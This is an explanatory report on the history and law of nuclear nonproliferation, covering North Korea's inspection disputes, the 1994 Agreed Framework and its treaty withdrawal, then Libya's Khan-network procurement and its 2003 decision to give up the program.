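The waste left from separating plutonium could help settle how much North Korea had separated. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. In the fall of 1992, IAEA member states gave the agency satellite pictures of two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might have put the waste.

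One of the two sites was a building about 150 meters from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two stories and trenches that could have carried pipes from the laboratory. In later pictures, earth covered the lower story. Two IAEA officials had visited in September, before the agency received the pictures, and had seen only a one-story building with military equipment in it. The other site had the layout of a Soviet-style waste store, much like one the inspectors knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Somebody had covered it with earth, removed the road and planted trees and shrubs.

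In May 1992 North Korea had invited IAEA officials to visit any site, declared or not. It now refused to let inspectors take samples at either place, saying that both were military and that the agency was using third-party information. The IAEA maintained that calling a site military could not exempt it from inspection if there was good reason to think it held nuclear waste.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, the agency's first such request for an undeclared site. The Board of Governors looked at the satellite pictures in closed session, endorsed the request on 25 February and asked for a report within a month. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal in June, just before it would have taken effect.

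On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the Board based this finding on North Korea's refusal of access. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The Board did not have to decide how much plutonium was missing. On 11 May the Security Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honor its safeguards agreement, but imposed no sanctions.

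The inspectors lost another source of evidence after North Korea began unloading the small reactor in May 1994 without the safeguards measures they had asked for. The inspectors wanted a few hundred rods from known positions in the core, because the irradiation of those rods would show whether the fuel had been there since 1986 or had replaced an earlier load. North Korea instead offered samples from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the core a rod had come from. Its technicians worked around the clock and had almost emptied the reactor by early June.

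### The Agreed Framework

The United States sought UN sanctions, which China and Japan opposed. The IAEA Board suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid, and North Korea left the agency but not the treaty. Former US President Jimmy Carter, who feared that sanctions would make war more likely, then flew to Pyongyang, and North Korea agreed to stop its program while talks continued. It had already offered in July 1993 to exchange its reactors for light-water reactors, a common type that is less suited to making plutonium for weapons.

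The United States and North Korea signed a deal on 21 October 1994, which the IAEA circulated as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994). North Korea would freeze five facilities within a month: the small reactor, the reprocessing plant, a fuel fabrication plant and two larger reactors under construction. It would also store the fuel it had just unloaded and not reprocess it, remain in the treaty and eventually dismantle the frozen plants. In return, the United States would arrange for light-water reactors totaling about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Until the first was running, North Korea would receive heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. The United States also promised formal assurances against nuclear attack, and both governments promised to move toward normal relations.

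North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its 1992 declaration until a "significant portion" of the new reactors was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear parts. The American negotiators had chosen this timing deliberately. In *Going Critical*, a history of the talks quoted by Lewis, three former US officials recall that the president and his advisers considered stopping further plutonium production more urgent than establishing how much North Korea already had.

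IAEA inspectors confirmed the freeze in November 1994 and stayed in the country to monitor it with seals, cameras and visits at less than an hour's notice. GAO found that by 1998 they were confident all five facilities had stopped. But North Korea would not let them put instruments on the liquid waste tanks or measure the plutonium in the stored fuel. It also gave them too little information to rule out hidden parts for the unfinished reactors. The IAEA had warned since 1995 that the chance of verifying the declaration "might be lost" unless North Korea agreed to preserve the evidence.

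The American side fell behind too. Builders did not break ground for the new reactors until August 1997. This delayed inspection of North Korea's past nuclear activities, which was tied to construction. Albright said in 2000, at an event with Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment, that everyone had expected inspection to begin in about five years, but that 2004 now looked likely. Oil deliveries continued, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2002) their annual cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million, and finding the money each year was a problem. From June 2001 the Bush administration pressed North Korea to start satisfying the IAEA well before the deal required it. In October 2002 US officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment, and the deal collapsed within months.

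### Was it worth it?

Albright's 1994 forecast suggests what the freeze prevented. He expected the small reactor to make about 5 kg of plutonium a year, or 40 kg from 1995 to 2002. Together with the roughly 25 kg in the stored fuel, that is about eight significant quantities. He expected the first of the larger reactors to add another 200 kg by the end of 2002 if it started in 1997, though US officials already doubted that North Korea could finish it quickly. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2005 that North Korea's stock of weapon-usable plutonium had grown from 4–6 kg to as much as 55 kg in the three years after the freeze ended.

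*The Incoherence of the Policymakers* (38 North, 2025) therefore calls the deal the "zenith of US success" and blames President George W. Bush for ending it. The article reviews a history by Joel Wit, who had coordinated the deal's implementation. Lewis argues that if the 2008 records are accurate, ending the deal was a "fateful error" that let North Korea go from no nuclear weapons to many. Peh and Park count the case as a success for detection, whatever happened later.

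Critics could answer that the United States had rewarded a government in breach of the treaty without resolving the breach. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement* (1995) noted that the Clinton administration conceded North Korea might already have one or two weapons. By November 2002, the Congressional Research Service was reporting that the secret enrichment program was generally seen as a major violation of the deal.

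Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the deal for the United States, now doubts that North Korea would ever have given up the bomb. In *The U.S. Failure to Disarm North Korea* (2025), he suggests that Kim Il Sung, the country's founding leader, already saw the bomb as essential to its survival in the 1980s, and that North Korea negotiated to get as much as it could while it kept working on it. Radchenko, using Soviet and Russian records, thinks Kim's intention to acquire nuclear weapons was neither firm nor irreversible. If Gallucci is right, the deal could only have delayed the bomb, but eight years without new plutonium was still a lot to get in exchange for the oil.

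But the freeze was easy to reverse. North Korea told the IAEA that it needed to run its plutonium-separation equipment briefly every month so that the equipment would still work if the deal collapsed. The fuel unloaded in 1994 was still in storage at the same site.

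## North Korea's withdrawal under Article X

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that period in 1993. It is the only member that has given notice of withdrawal, and the other members still do not agree on whether it has left.

### What the clause requires

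The withdrawal clause allows each member, "in exercising its national sovereignty", to leave the treaty if it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. The member must give all the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events.

Negotiators took most of the wording of Article X's withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) shows that the negotiators added the requirement that a withdrawing state notify the Security Council and state its reasons. Brazil objected that the Council could include states outside the treaty, and Romania wanted to delete the requirement to state reasons. According to *NPT Withdrawal* (Bunn and Rhinelander),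 the Soviet delegate replied that the treaty's effectiveness was closely tied to the Council's power to keep the peace.

The Soviet Union at first saw no need for a withdrawal clause, because it believed a sovereign state could always leave a treaty. American negotiators insisted on one and said the Senate would require it. West Germany and Italy wanted a way out if NATO dissolved, and they hoped to keep the option of a joint European nuclear force.

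The drafters deliberately left "extraordinary events" undefined. US officials gave as examples a breach by another member, the end of NATO and the outbreak of war. Nigeria wanted to add a neighbor's refusal to join the treaty, and Burma wanted to add a failure by the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. All of these depend on what other states do. Nielsen and Simpson found that negotiators had given little thought to a member that left without any such cause.

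### Two notices, ten years apart

According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011), North Korea gave two reasons in its withdrawal notice of 12 March 1993: Team Spirit, a US-South Korean military exercise that it called a "nuclear war rehearsal", and the IAEA's demand for a special inspection. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea agreed to a joint statement with the United States in which it suspended the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. It later claimed a "unique status" under the treaty, but the IAEA's governing bodies rejected the claim.

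The dispute that led to the second notice began in October 2002, when James Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, visited Pyongyang. US officials said afterwards that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment program. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, write that North Korean officials later denied having admitted this. The accusation was probably correct in substance, since North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010. But the scientists' visit could not show how far the work had got by 2002.

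The international consortium that supplied North Korea's oil under the 1994 deal suspended deliveries in November 2002. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, obstructed its cameras and ordered the inspectors out, which put the plutonium in the stored fuel back within its reach. The American response to North Korea's enrichment program had helped end the freeze on its plutonium program. A group of former US officials advising Senate Democrats estimated in March 2003 that the stored fuel held enough plutonium for five or six weapons, while the enrichment program would not produce significant amounts of enriched uranium for years.

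On 6 January 2003 the IAEA Board called on North Korea to readmit the inspectors, and four days later North Korea announced its withdrawal. In a letter to the treaty's members, it complained that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was targeting it for pre-emptive attack. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) quoted North Korea's assurance that its nuclear activities would serve only peaceful purposes "at this stage".

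### Was the withdrawal lawful?

North Korea claims that its 1993 notice of withdrawal was valid and that the suspension paused the notice period without cancelling the notice. If both claims are right, only one day of the period remained in 2003, so one day's notice was enough.

North Korea's claim that it needed to give only one more day's notice in 2003 is the weak part of its case. The 1993 statement referred to suspending the withdrawal, which supports the claim, but Article X has no provision for suspension. The three-month notice period gives other governments time to react, and they would lose that time if a state could keep the last day in reserve for ten years. North Korea also cited new events in 2003. If those were its reasons for leaving, it should have stated them in a new notice with its own three months.

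North Korea's withdrawal may have taken effect even if its notice was defective. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that Article X words the three months' notice as a promise, not a condition of leaving. On that reading, the withdrawal could take effect at once, and any state harmed by the short notice could in theory claim reparation. Alternatively, the withdrawal arguably took effect after three months, on 10 April 2003. The disputed day therefore matters now only to someone who thinks the notice was so flawed that the three months never began.

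Article X also requires that North Korea's reasons be extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty. The special inspection requested in 1993 does not easily fit, since the safeguards agreement provided for such inspections and North Korea's own declaration had prompted the request. The 2003 complaint about a nuclear threat from the United States comes closer, because American officials had named the outbreak of war as a possible ground for withdrawal. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, nevertheless finds none of North Korea's arguments persuasive.

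Article X lets the withdrawing state decide for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Kirgis therefore argues that North Korea did not have to be right about American intentions. Customary law may require it to have decided in good faith, but the treaty does not appoint anyone to check. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review and criticize a state's reasons but cannot veto its withdrawal. Bunn and Rhinelander, however, think the Council could delay or forbid a withdrawal that threatened the peace.

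These two positions are compatible if the Council's power comes from the UN Charter rather than the treaty. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can give binding orders to deal with a threat to the peace, whether or not the state belongs to the NPT. It could order North Korea to accept inspectors even if the withdrawal was valid. Article X adds only early warning and a written explanation.

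Under the general law of treaties, a state that withdraws remains liable for breaches it committed as a member. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no court to hear such claims, so this liability has had little practical effect. Withdrawal can also end inspections. North Korea's safeguards agreement lasts only while it is a party to the treaty, so a valid withdrawal would have released it from the obligation it was breaking.

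### Neither in nor out

Kucia reported in *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats* that the United States, Russia and Britain, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official membership record, disagreed on how to treat North Korea when its three months' notice ran out. Members were due to meet in Geneva less than three weeks later, and someone had to decide whether to put out a nameplate for North Korea. The chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, consulted the members and found "diverging views", according to his statement reproduced by UNIDIR (2020). He took custody of the nameplate and did not open a debate, and later chairs did the same.

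Other governments and international bodies have taken inconsistent positions on the withdrawal. In February 2003 a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, "noted the withdrawal", reportedly after North Korean lobbying. Japan said in April that it did not recognize the withdrawal. A United Nations review of the year's legal activities described it as the first in the treaty's history, yet the UN still includes North Korea in its count of 191 treaty members. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* still list North Korea's safeguards agreement and the date in 1992 when it took effect.

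In October 2006 the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1718 that North Korea retract its "announcement of withdrawal" and return to the treaty. This wording leaves unclear whether North Korea had left, since the demand for a retraction suggests that it had not quite done so and the demand for a return suggests that it had. The 2010 review conference also urged it to return. At the 2026 conference Russia tried to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons program, over South Korean objections, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). North Korea's UN ambassador said during the conference that outsiders' claims would not change the country's status as a nuclear-armed state, according to CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non proliferation treaty* (2026).

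The ambiguity over North Korea's status lets treaty members keep insisting that it has obligations, and avoid approving an exit by a state in breach, without having to reach a decision that some of them would block. The ambiguity has also mattered less since 2006, because Resolution 1718 ordered North Korea to observe the obligations that apply to treaty members, whatever its status. But members still have no agreed ruling to apply if another state gives defective notice of withdrawal.

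### Why the Security Council imposed no penalty

On 12 February 2003 the IAEA Board voted 31 to none to report North Korea to the Security Council, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) gives an almost daily account of what followed. The Council passed the report to a group of experts a week later. On 8 April China, with strong Russian support, blocked a statement criticizing North Korea. The Council met in private the next day, one day before the three-month notice period ended, and its president told reporters that the members had "expressed their concern".

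Bunn and Rhinelander write that in 1993 most of the Security Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but that China's opposition reduced the demand to a request for inspections. In 2003 China and Russia, which could both veto a resolution, argued that Council action would disrupt diplomacy. China may have pressured North Korea privately. Reuters reported that China cut off North Korea's oil for three days in March after a missile test, though Chinese officials called the interruption unintentional.

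The veto is only part of the explanation, because the United States was not asking for penalties either. American officials said sanctions were "not an issue right now" and that they wanted talks involving North Korea's neighbors. North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The Council was also bitterly divided over the invasion of Iraq. Du Preez and Potter add that Pakistan, then a member of the Council, had never joined the treaty and had reportedly cooperated with North Korea on missiles and enrichment.

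The invasion gave North Korea another argument for keeping its program. Its foreign ministry said on 6 April that Iraq had shown that disarming through inspection "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it". The statement was partly propaganda, and North Korea had expelled its inspectors three months before the war began. But Iraq had let inspectors in and the United States had invaded anyway, so American assurances were harder to believe.

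### From withdrawal to an arsenal

US officials reported in late February 2003 that the small reactor at Yongbyon was running again. China hosted talks from April, and Japan, Russia and South Korea later joined them. In a joint statement in September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the treaty at an early date, but the talks stalled soon afterwards. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

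The Council adopted sanctions within a week of North Korea's first nuclear test. China and Russia, which had refused even a critical statement in 2003, voted for them. The Council tightened the sanctions after a second test in 2009, as the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) notes. Both sets of measures were responses to the tests, and the Council never imposed a penalty for the withdrawal itself.

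North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, most recently in 2017. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that estimates put its arsenal at "a few dozen warheads", according to Euronews (2026). President Trump gave a figure of 57 in August, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026). The IAEA has had no access to the country since 2009, so no inspector can confirm such an exact number, and Grossi's vaguer estimate better reflects what outsiders know.

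North Korea is expanding its capacity to enrich uranium. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reported in September that a new building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium, and that North Korea had started operating an enlarged annex at a second site, Kangson. In November, Grossi also reported an extension to the original Yongbyon plant, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). The September findings came from satellite images and published material, including photographs in North Korean state media. These sources can show a building's size but not how much enriched uranium it produces.

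The Council's oversight has weakened over the same period. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reported that the committee supervising the North Korean sanctions had no chair because Council members could not agree on how to divide such posts for the year.

### Proposals to make leaving costlier

Several governments and expert groups responded to the 2003 withdrawal by proposing changes to what happens when a state leaves the treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander collected these proposals before the 2005 review conference. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to North Korea.

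| Proposal | Main backers | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A departing state gives back nuclear material and equipment it obtained from others as a member | France | Little: North Korea had copied its reactor from a published British design and probably mined its own uranium |
| Safeguards continue after exit on everything the state had as a member | Germany; a group at Stanford and Princeton | The reactor and the stored fuel would have stayed under inspection, if North Korea had let inspectors in |
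| A state in breach cannot leave | Germany | It would have ruled out the 2003 exit, but the 1993 notice came 20 days before the IAEA Board's finding |
| Notice triggers an immediate check of the state's compliance | A UN panel of former ministers and presidents | Inspectors would have needed a Council order and North Korean cooperation |
| Notice triggers an automatic Security Council review | Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA | The Council did meet in April 2003, and only expressed concern |

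Continuing safeguards are the most useful idea on this list because they would remove the main legal benefit of leaving. They would also make refusal easier to judge, since a former member that expelled inspectors would be breaking a current obligation. But no rule can keep inspectors in a country that is willing to expel them, and an automatic review helps only if the Council's members want to act. To address this, the Stanford and Princeton group proposed that the Council declare in advance that such a withdrawal threatens the peace, and prepare a series of escalating measures. That would shift the burden onto governments that wanted to do nothing, although each later measure would presumably still face a veto.

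None of these proposals has become a binding general rule. An amendment to the treaty needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's Board. It binds only the states that ratify it, so a government considering withdrawal could decline. Review conferences can interpret the treaty, but they work by consensus. Their draft rules for 2026, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allow a two-thirds vote on substantive matters after all efforts at agreement have failed, but members have avoided using it. Many non-aligned states also oppose new limits on a right they regard as sovereign, particularly while the nuclear-weapon states put off disarmament.

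Resolution 1887, which the Security Council adopted in 2009, came closest to success. The Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. It also encouraged exporters to reserve the right in their contracts to demand the return of what they had supplied, and urged them to require that safeguards continue on those supplies. Exporters can adopt both conditions without waiting for a consensus. This approach works best against a state that depends on imports, and North Korea's plutonium program largely did not depend on them.

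### Does an exit clause weaken a treaty?

Ahlström compares North Korea's withdrawal with that of the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defenses. The United States left in 2002 under a similar clause because its plans would have broken that treaty, whereas North Korea had already broken the NPT when it left. Neither state suffered for leaving, and he worries that this makes it easier for others to withdraw. A state can also gain legally by leaving. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, an essay published by the European Society of International Law, argues that withdrawal would put Iran on the same legal footing as India, Israel and Pakistan, whose programs others cannot challenge under the treaty.

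The negotiating history supports keeping a withdrawal clause. West Germany and Italy, two of the states whose membership mattered most, refused to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely while other states kept theirs. Besides the withdrawal clause, they obtained a 25-year limit, after which the members would decide how long to extend the treaty. Because they got both, it is hard to tell whether the withdrawal clause alone would have brought them in, or whether they would have stayed out without it. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, leaving withdrawal under Article X as the only exit it provides.

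A treaty without the withdrawal clause might not have kept North Korea in either. North Korea could have claimed the inherent right to leave that the Soviet Union had said every state possessed, and left without giving notice or reasons. It could also have stayed a member and barred the inspectors, or hidden its nuclear work as Iraq had done. Its 1993 notice at least made the danger public and set a deadline, and the talks held before that deadline led to the eight-year freeze. In 2003 North Korea avoided most of the notice period, but the Security Council still had three months before 10 April, the later date given for the withdrawal, and did not use them.

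Du Preez and Potter warned in 2003 that other states might follow North Korea out of the treaty. None had done so by November 2026, although Iranian politicians were openly debating it. This is some evidence that an exit clause does not by itself lead to mass withdrawal. It is weaker evidence that leaving has serious consequences, because most members have not wanted to build a bomb and so have had no reason to leave.

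## Libya: buying a weapons program and giving it up

Unlike North Korea, which built its first weapons mostly with its own engineers, Libya had few nuclear engineers. It had plenty of oil money, and it spent more than three decades trying to buy the nuclear technology it could not make itself. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up the program in a deal with Britain and the United States. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011, and North Korea has since cited his fall as a reason to keep its own weapons.

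After taking power in 1969, Qaddafi first tried to buy a finished bomb. According to the book chapter *They Will Laugh at Us*, Libyan envoys approached China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, and all three refused. Libya also gave Pakistan's nuclear program $100 million to $500 million during the 1970s in exchange for "full access", but seems to have received only some training. Libya joined the treaty in 1975 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying a research reactor. At first Qaddafi wanted prestige in the Arab world and a counterweight to Israel's weapons. After US aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, he also wanted to deter the United States.

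Libya's money could not make up for its shortage of trained people. Around 1980, an IAEA mission sent to help with civilian research found equipment idle because Libya had too few people to run it. A foreign expert then helped Libyan technicians work on centrifuges until 1992, but they never produced one that ran. Meanwhile, US pressure blocked Libya's purchases of nuclear plants from Belgium and Argentina.

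### A supply chain for centrifuges

A.Q. Khan, a national hero in Pakistan for his work on its enrichment program, ran a black-market network that sold nuclear technology. By Libya's account in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), he offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, and Libya declined because it lacked the people and industry to use it. The two sides made a deal in 1991, but Libya thought the designs were not worth what it had paid, and UN sanctions in 1992 delayed the rest of the deal. Libya returned to the network in 1995.

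Khan supplied the know-how. Middlemen split each order into parts, found companies to make them and arranged the shipping. The IAEA traced the companies and other participants to 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, Malaysia, South Africa, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. A workshop can make one component without knowing what the finished machine is for, and its government may see no reason to stop the export. Another intermediary had already used similar methods for Libya. In 1986 engineers designed a small reprocessing plant without ever learning who the customer was. They knew only that the work was secret and that the site would be hot and dry.

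The network could also sell the same goods to more than one buyer. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered in 1991 stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and received some. Designs, including material on nuclear weapons, circulated as computer files. The IAEA found this particularly disturbing because files are easy to copy.

All this weakened the treaty's export rules, which work best when a buyer has to order a whole plant from a company whose government monitors exports. Pakistan, where the centrifuge designs came from, had never joined the treaty.

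In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid Khan $100 million to $200 million for a complete enrichment plant, due by June 2003. The package included installation, training, warhead blueprints of Chinese origin and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas. Libya received far less than it ordered:

| Item | Ordered or discussed | Delivered | What Libya did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
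| Older centrifuges | 20 machines and parts for 200 more | In 1997 | Ran a single machine by October 2000; began three small cascades but finished none |
| Advanced centrifuges | 10,000 | Two in 2000, then many parts from December 2002 | Could not assemble the parts, because none of them were rotating parts |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes | Stored it |
| Uranium conversion plant | A modular plant from a Japanese company | In 1986, without assembly instructions | Assembled part of it but never ran it |
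| Weapon designs | Blueprints and manufacturing documents | In late 2001 or early 2002 | No sign of any work |

The missing rotating parts are the hardest centrifuge components to make. Libya also had 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, but no plant to convert it into hexafluoride. If the two tonnes of hexafluoride contained natural uranium, they held less than 10 kg of uranium-235, well under half a significant quantity, and an enrichment plant would recover only some of that. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture weapon components. Libya could not have completed its program without years of further help from the network.

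### Nine months of secret talks

British and Libyan intelligence officers already had a channel for discussing the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bombing killed 270 people, and Britain and the United States held Libya responsible. In March 2003 Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, used this channel to offer to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. Drawing on interviews with officials who took part, Tobey (2017) writes in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* that a British officer brought the message to Washington just as the invasion of Iraq began.

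President Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, decided to test the offer through their intelligence services. They didn't tell Israel or most of their own officials, including John Bolton, the State Department's arms control chief, who was known for opposing compromise.

Three meetings in Europe made little progress. According to Tobey, Kusa made clear at the first, in April, that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed, and suggested that it would give up its secret programs. But the Americans wanted verification before they made the gesture of good faith that the Libyans wanted as a first step. In September Qaddafi received Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague in an office that American bombers had hit in 1986. He said he wanted to "clean the file", but angrily denied having any banned weapons.

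By then the CIA had recruited informants inside Khan's network, who helped it identify a shipment of centrifuge parts from Malaysia aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 3 October 2003 the ship was diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where authorities removed five containers labeled as used machine parts. Bolton, who knew about the seizure but not the talks, wanted to announce it at a press conference. Bush and Blair kept it secret, and a British officer told the Libyans privately four days later. The Libyans replied that people unaware of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began.

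American and British experts were in Libya within two weeks, but the Libyans still hid most of the nuclear program. On 20 November Kappes gave Kusa a recording of a February 2002 conversation about enrichment between Khan and the head of Libya's program. The experts visited again from 1 to 12 December, and this time the Libyans admitted that they had been seeking nuclear weapons and showed them the warhead designs.

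The last dispute was over the wording of a public statement, since Libya's first draft did not mention its banned weapons programs. After six hours of argument in London and a phone call from Blair to Qaddafi, Libya's foreign minister announced on 19 December that the country would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles.

The IAEA (2004) told its members that inspectors listed and sealed the sensitive nuclear items in January 2004, and that American and British staff helped ship them out. By September everything Libya had bought from Khan was gone. Khan had confessed on Pakistani television that February and received a pardon.

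### A violation without a penalty

The IAEA had inspected Libya's declared sites since the early 1980s without uncovering the secret program, and Britain and the United States did not tell the agency about their experts' visits. Libya briefed the agency's Director General the day after the announcement. On 10 March 2004 the Board of Governors found that Libya's past failures to report constituted non-compliance. In the same resolution, attached to Annan (2004), *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*, the Board commended Libya for correcting them and asked that the Security Council be told "for information purposes only".

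The Board had treated Romania similarly in 1992, but there a new government was reporting what a fallen dictator had done, while Qaddafi was confessing to his own violations, which went back two decades. The leniency was probably sensible, because punishing Libya would have given other governments a reason not to confess. But it also meant that a state could seek nuclear weapons for years and face no formal penalty under the treaty if it stopped in time.

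Libya's confession also had gaps. The history it gave inspectors in December 2003 left out its dealings with Khan before 1995, which the IAEA learned about in 2007 from members of his network. In 2008 the agency said the issues it had reported to the Board were no longer outstanding, but it called many of Libya's statements only "not inconsistent" with its findings. The agency uses that phrase when it has too little evidence to confirm a statement but none that contradicts it.

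### Why Qaddafi gave it up

Writers offer four main explanations for Libya's decision to give up its weapons program: fear after the invasion of Iraq, sanctions, exposure of the Khan network, and technical failure. The order of events helps to test these explanations.

| Date | Pressure or opening | What Libya did |
|---|---|---|
| April 1986 | US air strikes | Continued its secret work |
| 1992 | UN sanctions over Lockerbie | Paused its deal with Khan, then revived the program in 1995 |
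| April–May 1999 | UN sanctions suspended, secret talks with the US began | Offered to end its weapons programs but kept buying |
| September 2001 | Al-Qaeda's attacks on the US | Helped the US against terrorism and paid for an enrichment plant |
| March 2003 | Invasion of Iraq imminent | Offered to talk, and in April admitted in general terms to breaking arms treaties |
| August–September 2003 | Lockerbie settled, UN sanctions lifted | Invited the negotiators to Tripoli, where Qaddafi denied having banned weapons |
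| October–November 2003 | Ship seized, recording produced | Admitted experts, then confessed in December |
| 13 December 2003 | US troops captured Saddam Hussein | Hesitated |

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the use of force. Cheney liked to point out that Libya's announcement came days after Saddam's capture. But Libya had already made its main admissions by then, and the capture made Qaddafi hesitate. The invasion of Iraq is stronger evidence for their view, because Libya's offer to talk reached Washington as it began. Qaddafi was clearly frightened, but fear also gave him a reason to keep quiet. He told his foreign minister that the West would use a confession to "implicate" Libya as it had Saddam. Kusa made only a general admission in April, Qaddafi was still denying in September that he had banned weapons, and the centrifuge parts kept coming.

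In *Who "Won" Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock accept that American force played a part but think it was probably not the most important factor. They give more weight to sanctions and diplomacy. American companies had built much of Libya's oil industry, and US sanctions cut off its supply of spare parts. By 1999, the head of the national oil company was describing searches through junkyards for parts. Qaddafi also faced Islamist attacks and a stagnant economy, and in 1998 he sided with advisers who wanted foreign investment. Jentleson and Whytock argue that he could safely make a deal because Washington was asking him to change his policies and had stopped demanding his removal.

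Hardship alone does not easily explain why Qaddafi took so long to give in, since sanctions had been in place for years and Libya's oil revenue had roughly doubled between 1998 and the early 2000s. The Lockerbie settlement helps explain the delay. Libya agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the victims' families, and in September 2003 the Security Council lifted its sanctions. The United States abstained and kept its own, citing Libya's weapons programs and history of terrorism, as the Arms Control Association reported. The weapons were now the main obstacle to ending the American sanctions. In a study of Libya's decision, W.Q. Bowen stresses that only Washington could give the Libyans what they most wanted, an end to those sanctions and renewed relations.

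The exposure of its program best explains when Libya confessed. Libya let in experts after the BBC China seizure and admitted to seeking weapons after hearing the recording, and at each step it conceded little more than the other side already knew. *They Will Laugh at Us* adds that secrecy mattered as much as the evidence. Saif al-Islam later said that the discreet handling of the seizure had convinced his father that he was dealing with people who wanted an agreement rather than a pretext for war. The chapter has less direct evidence of how Tripoli received such signals, and Saif had an interest in presenting the decision as an act of trust. But exposure cannot explain why Libya approached the British in March, when it did not yet know how much they had learned.

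Libyan officials disagreed about whether technical failure explained the decision to give up the program. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed them in 2005 and 2006, reports that some said it had not been much of a program. Others, including Saif and the program's head, said it had been five years from the threshold of a weapon. She calls that estimate clearly unrealistic, but thinks senior officials may have believed it. Libya's purchase of a plant for 10,000 centrifuges also suggests that the government had not written the program off.

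Sanctions seem to have given Libya its lasting motive for a deal, and the Lockerbie settlement removed an obstacle to one. The invasion of Iraq probably hastened Libya's approach to Britain, but made confessing look more dangerous. The seizure settled the matter, partly because the program was so weak. Libya could not make the missing parts itself, and it had just learned that its only supplier was compromised.

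### The overthrow in 2011

The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya had also wanted a security guarantee, but the 2003 deal did not include one. In June 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other's territory or political independence. By then many of the officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed felt cheated, because the economic benefits had been smaller than they had hoped.

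An uprising began in February 2011. On 17 March the Security Council authorized "all necessary means" to protect civilians, and a US-led coalition began bombing two days later. NATO took over the campaign, which lasted about seven months. Rebels killed Qaddafi in October. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO's main aim was to overthrow him rather than protect civilians. *They Will Laugh at Us* concludes that Britain broke its written promise and the United States broke an assurance. Britain could answer that the Council had authorized force, though not the removal of the government.

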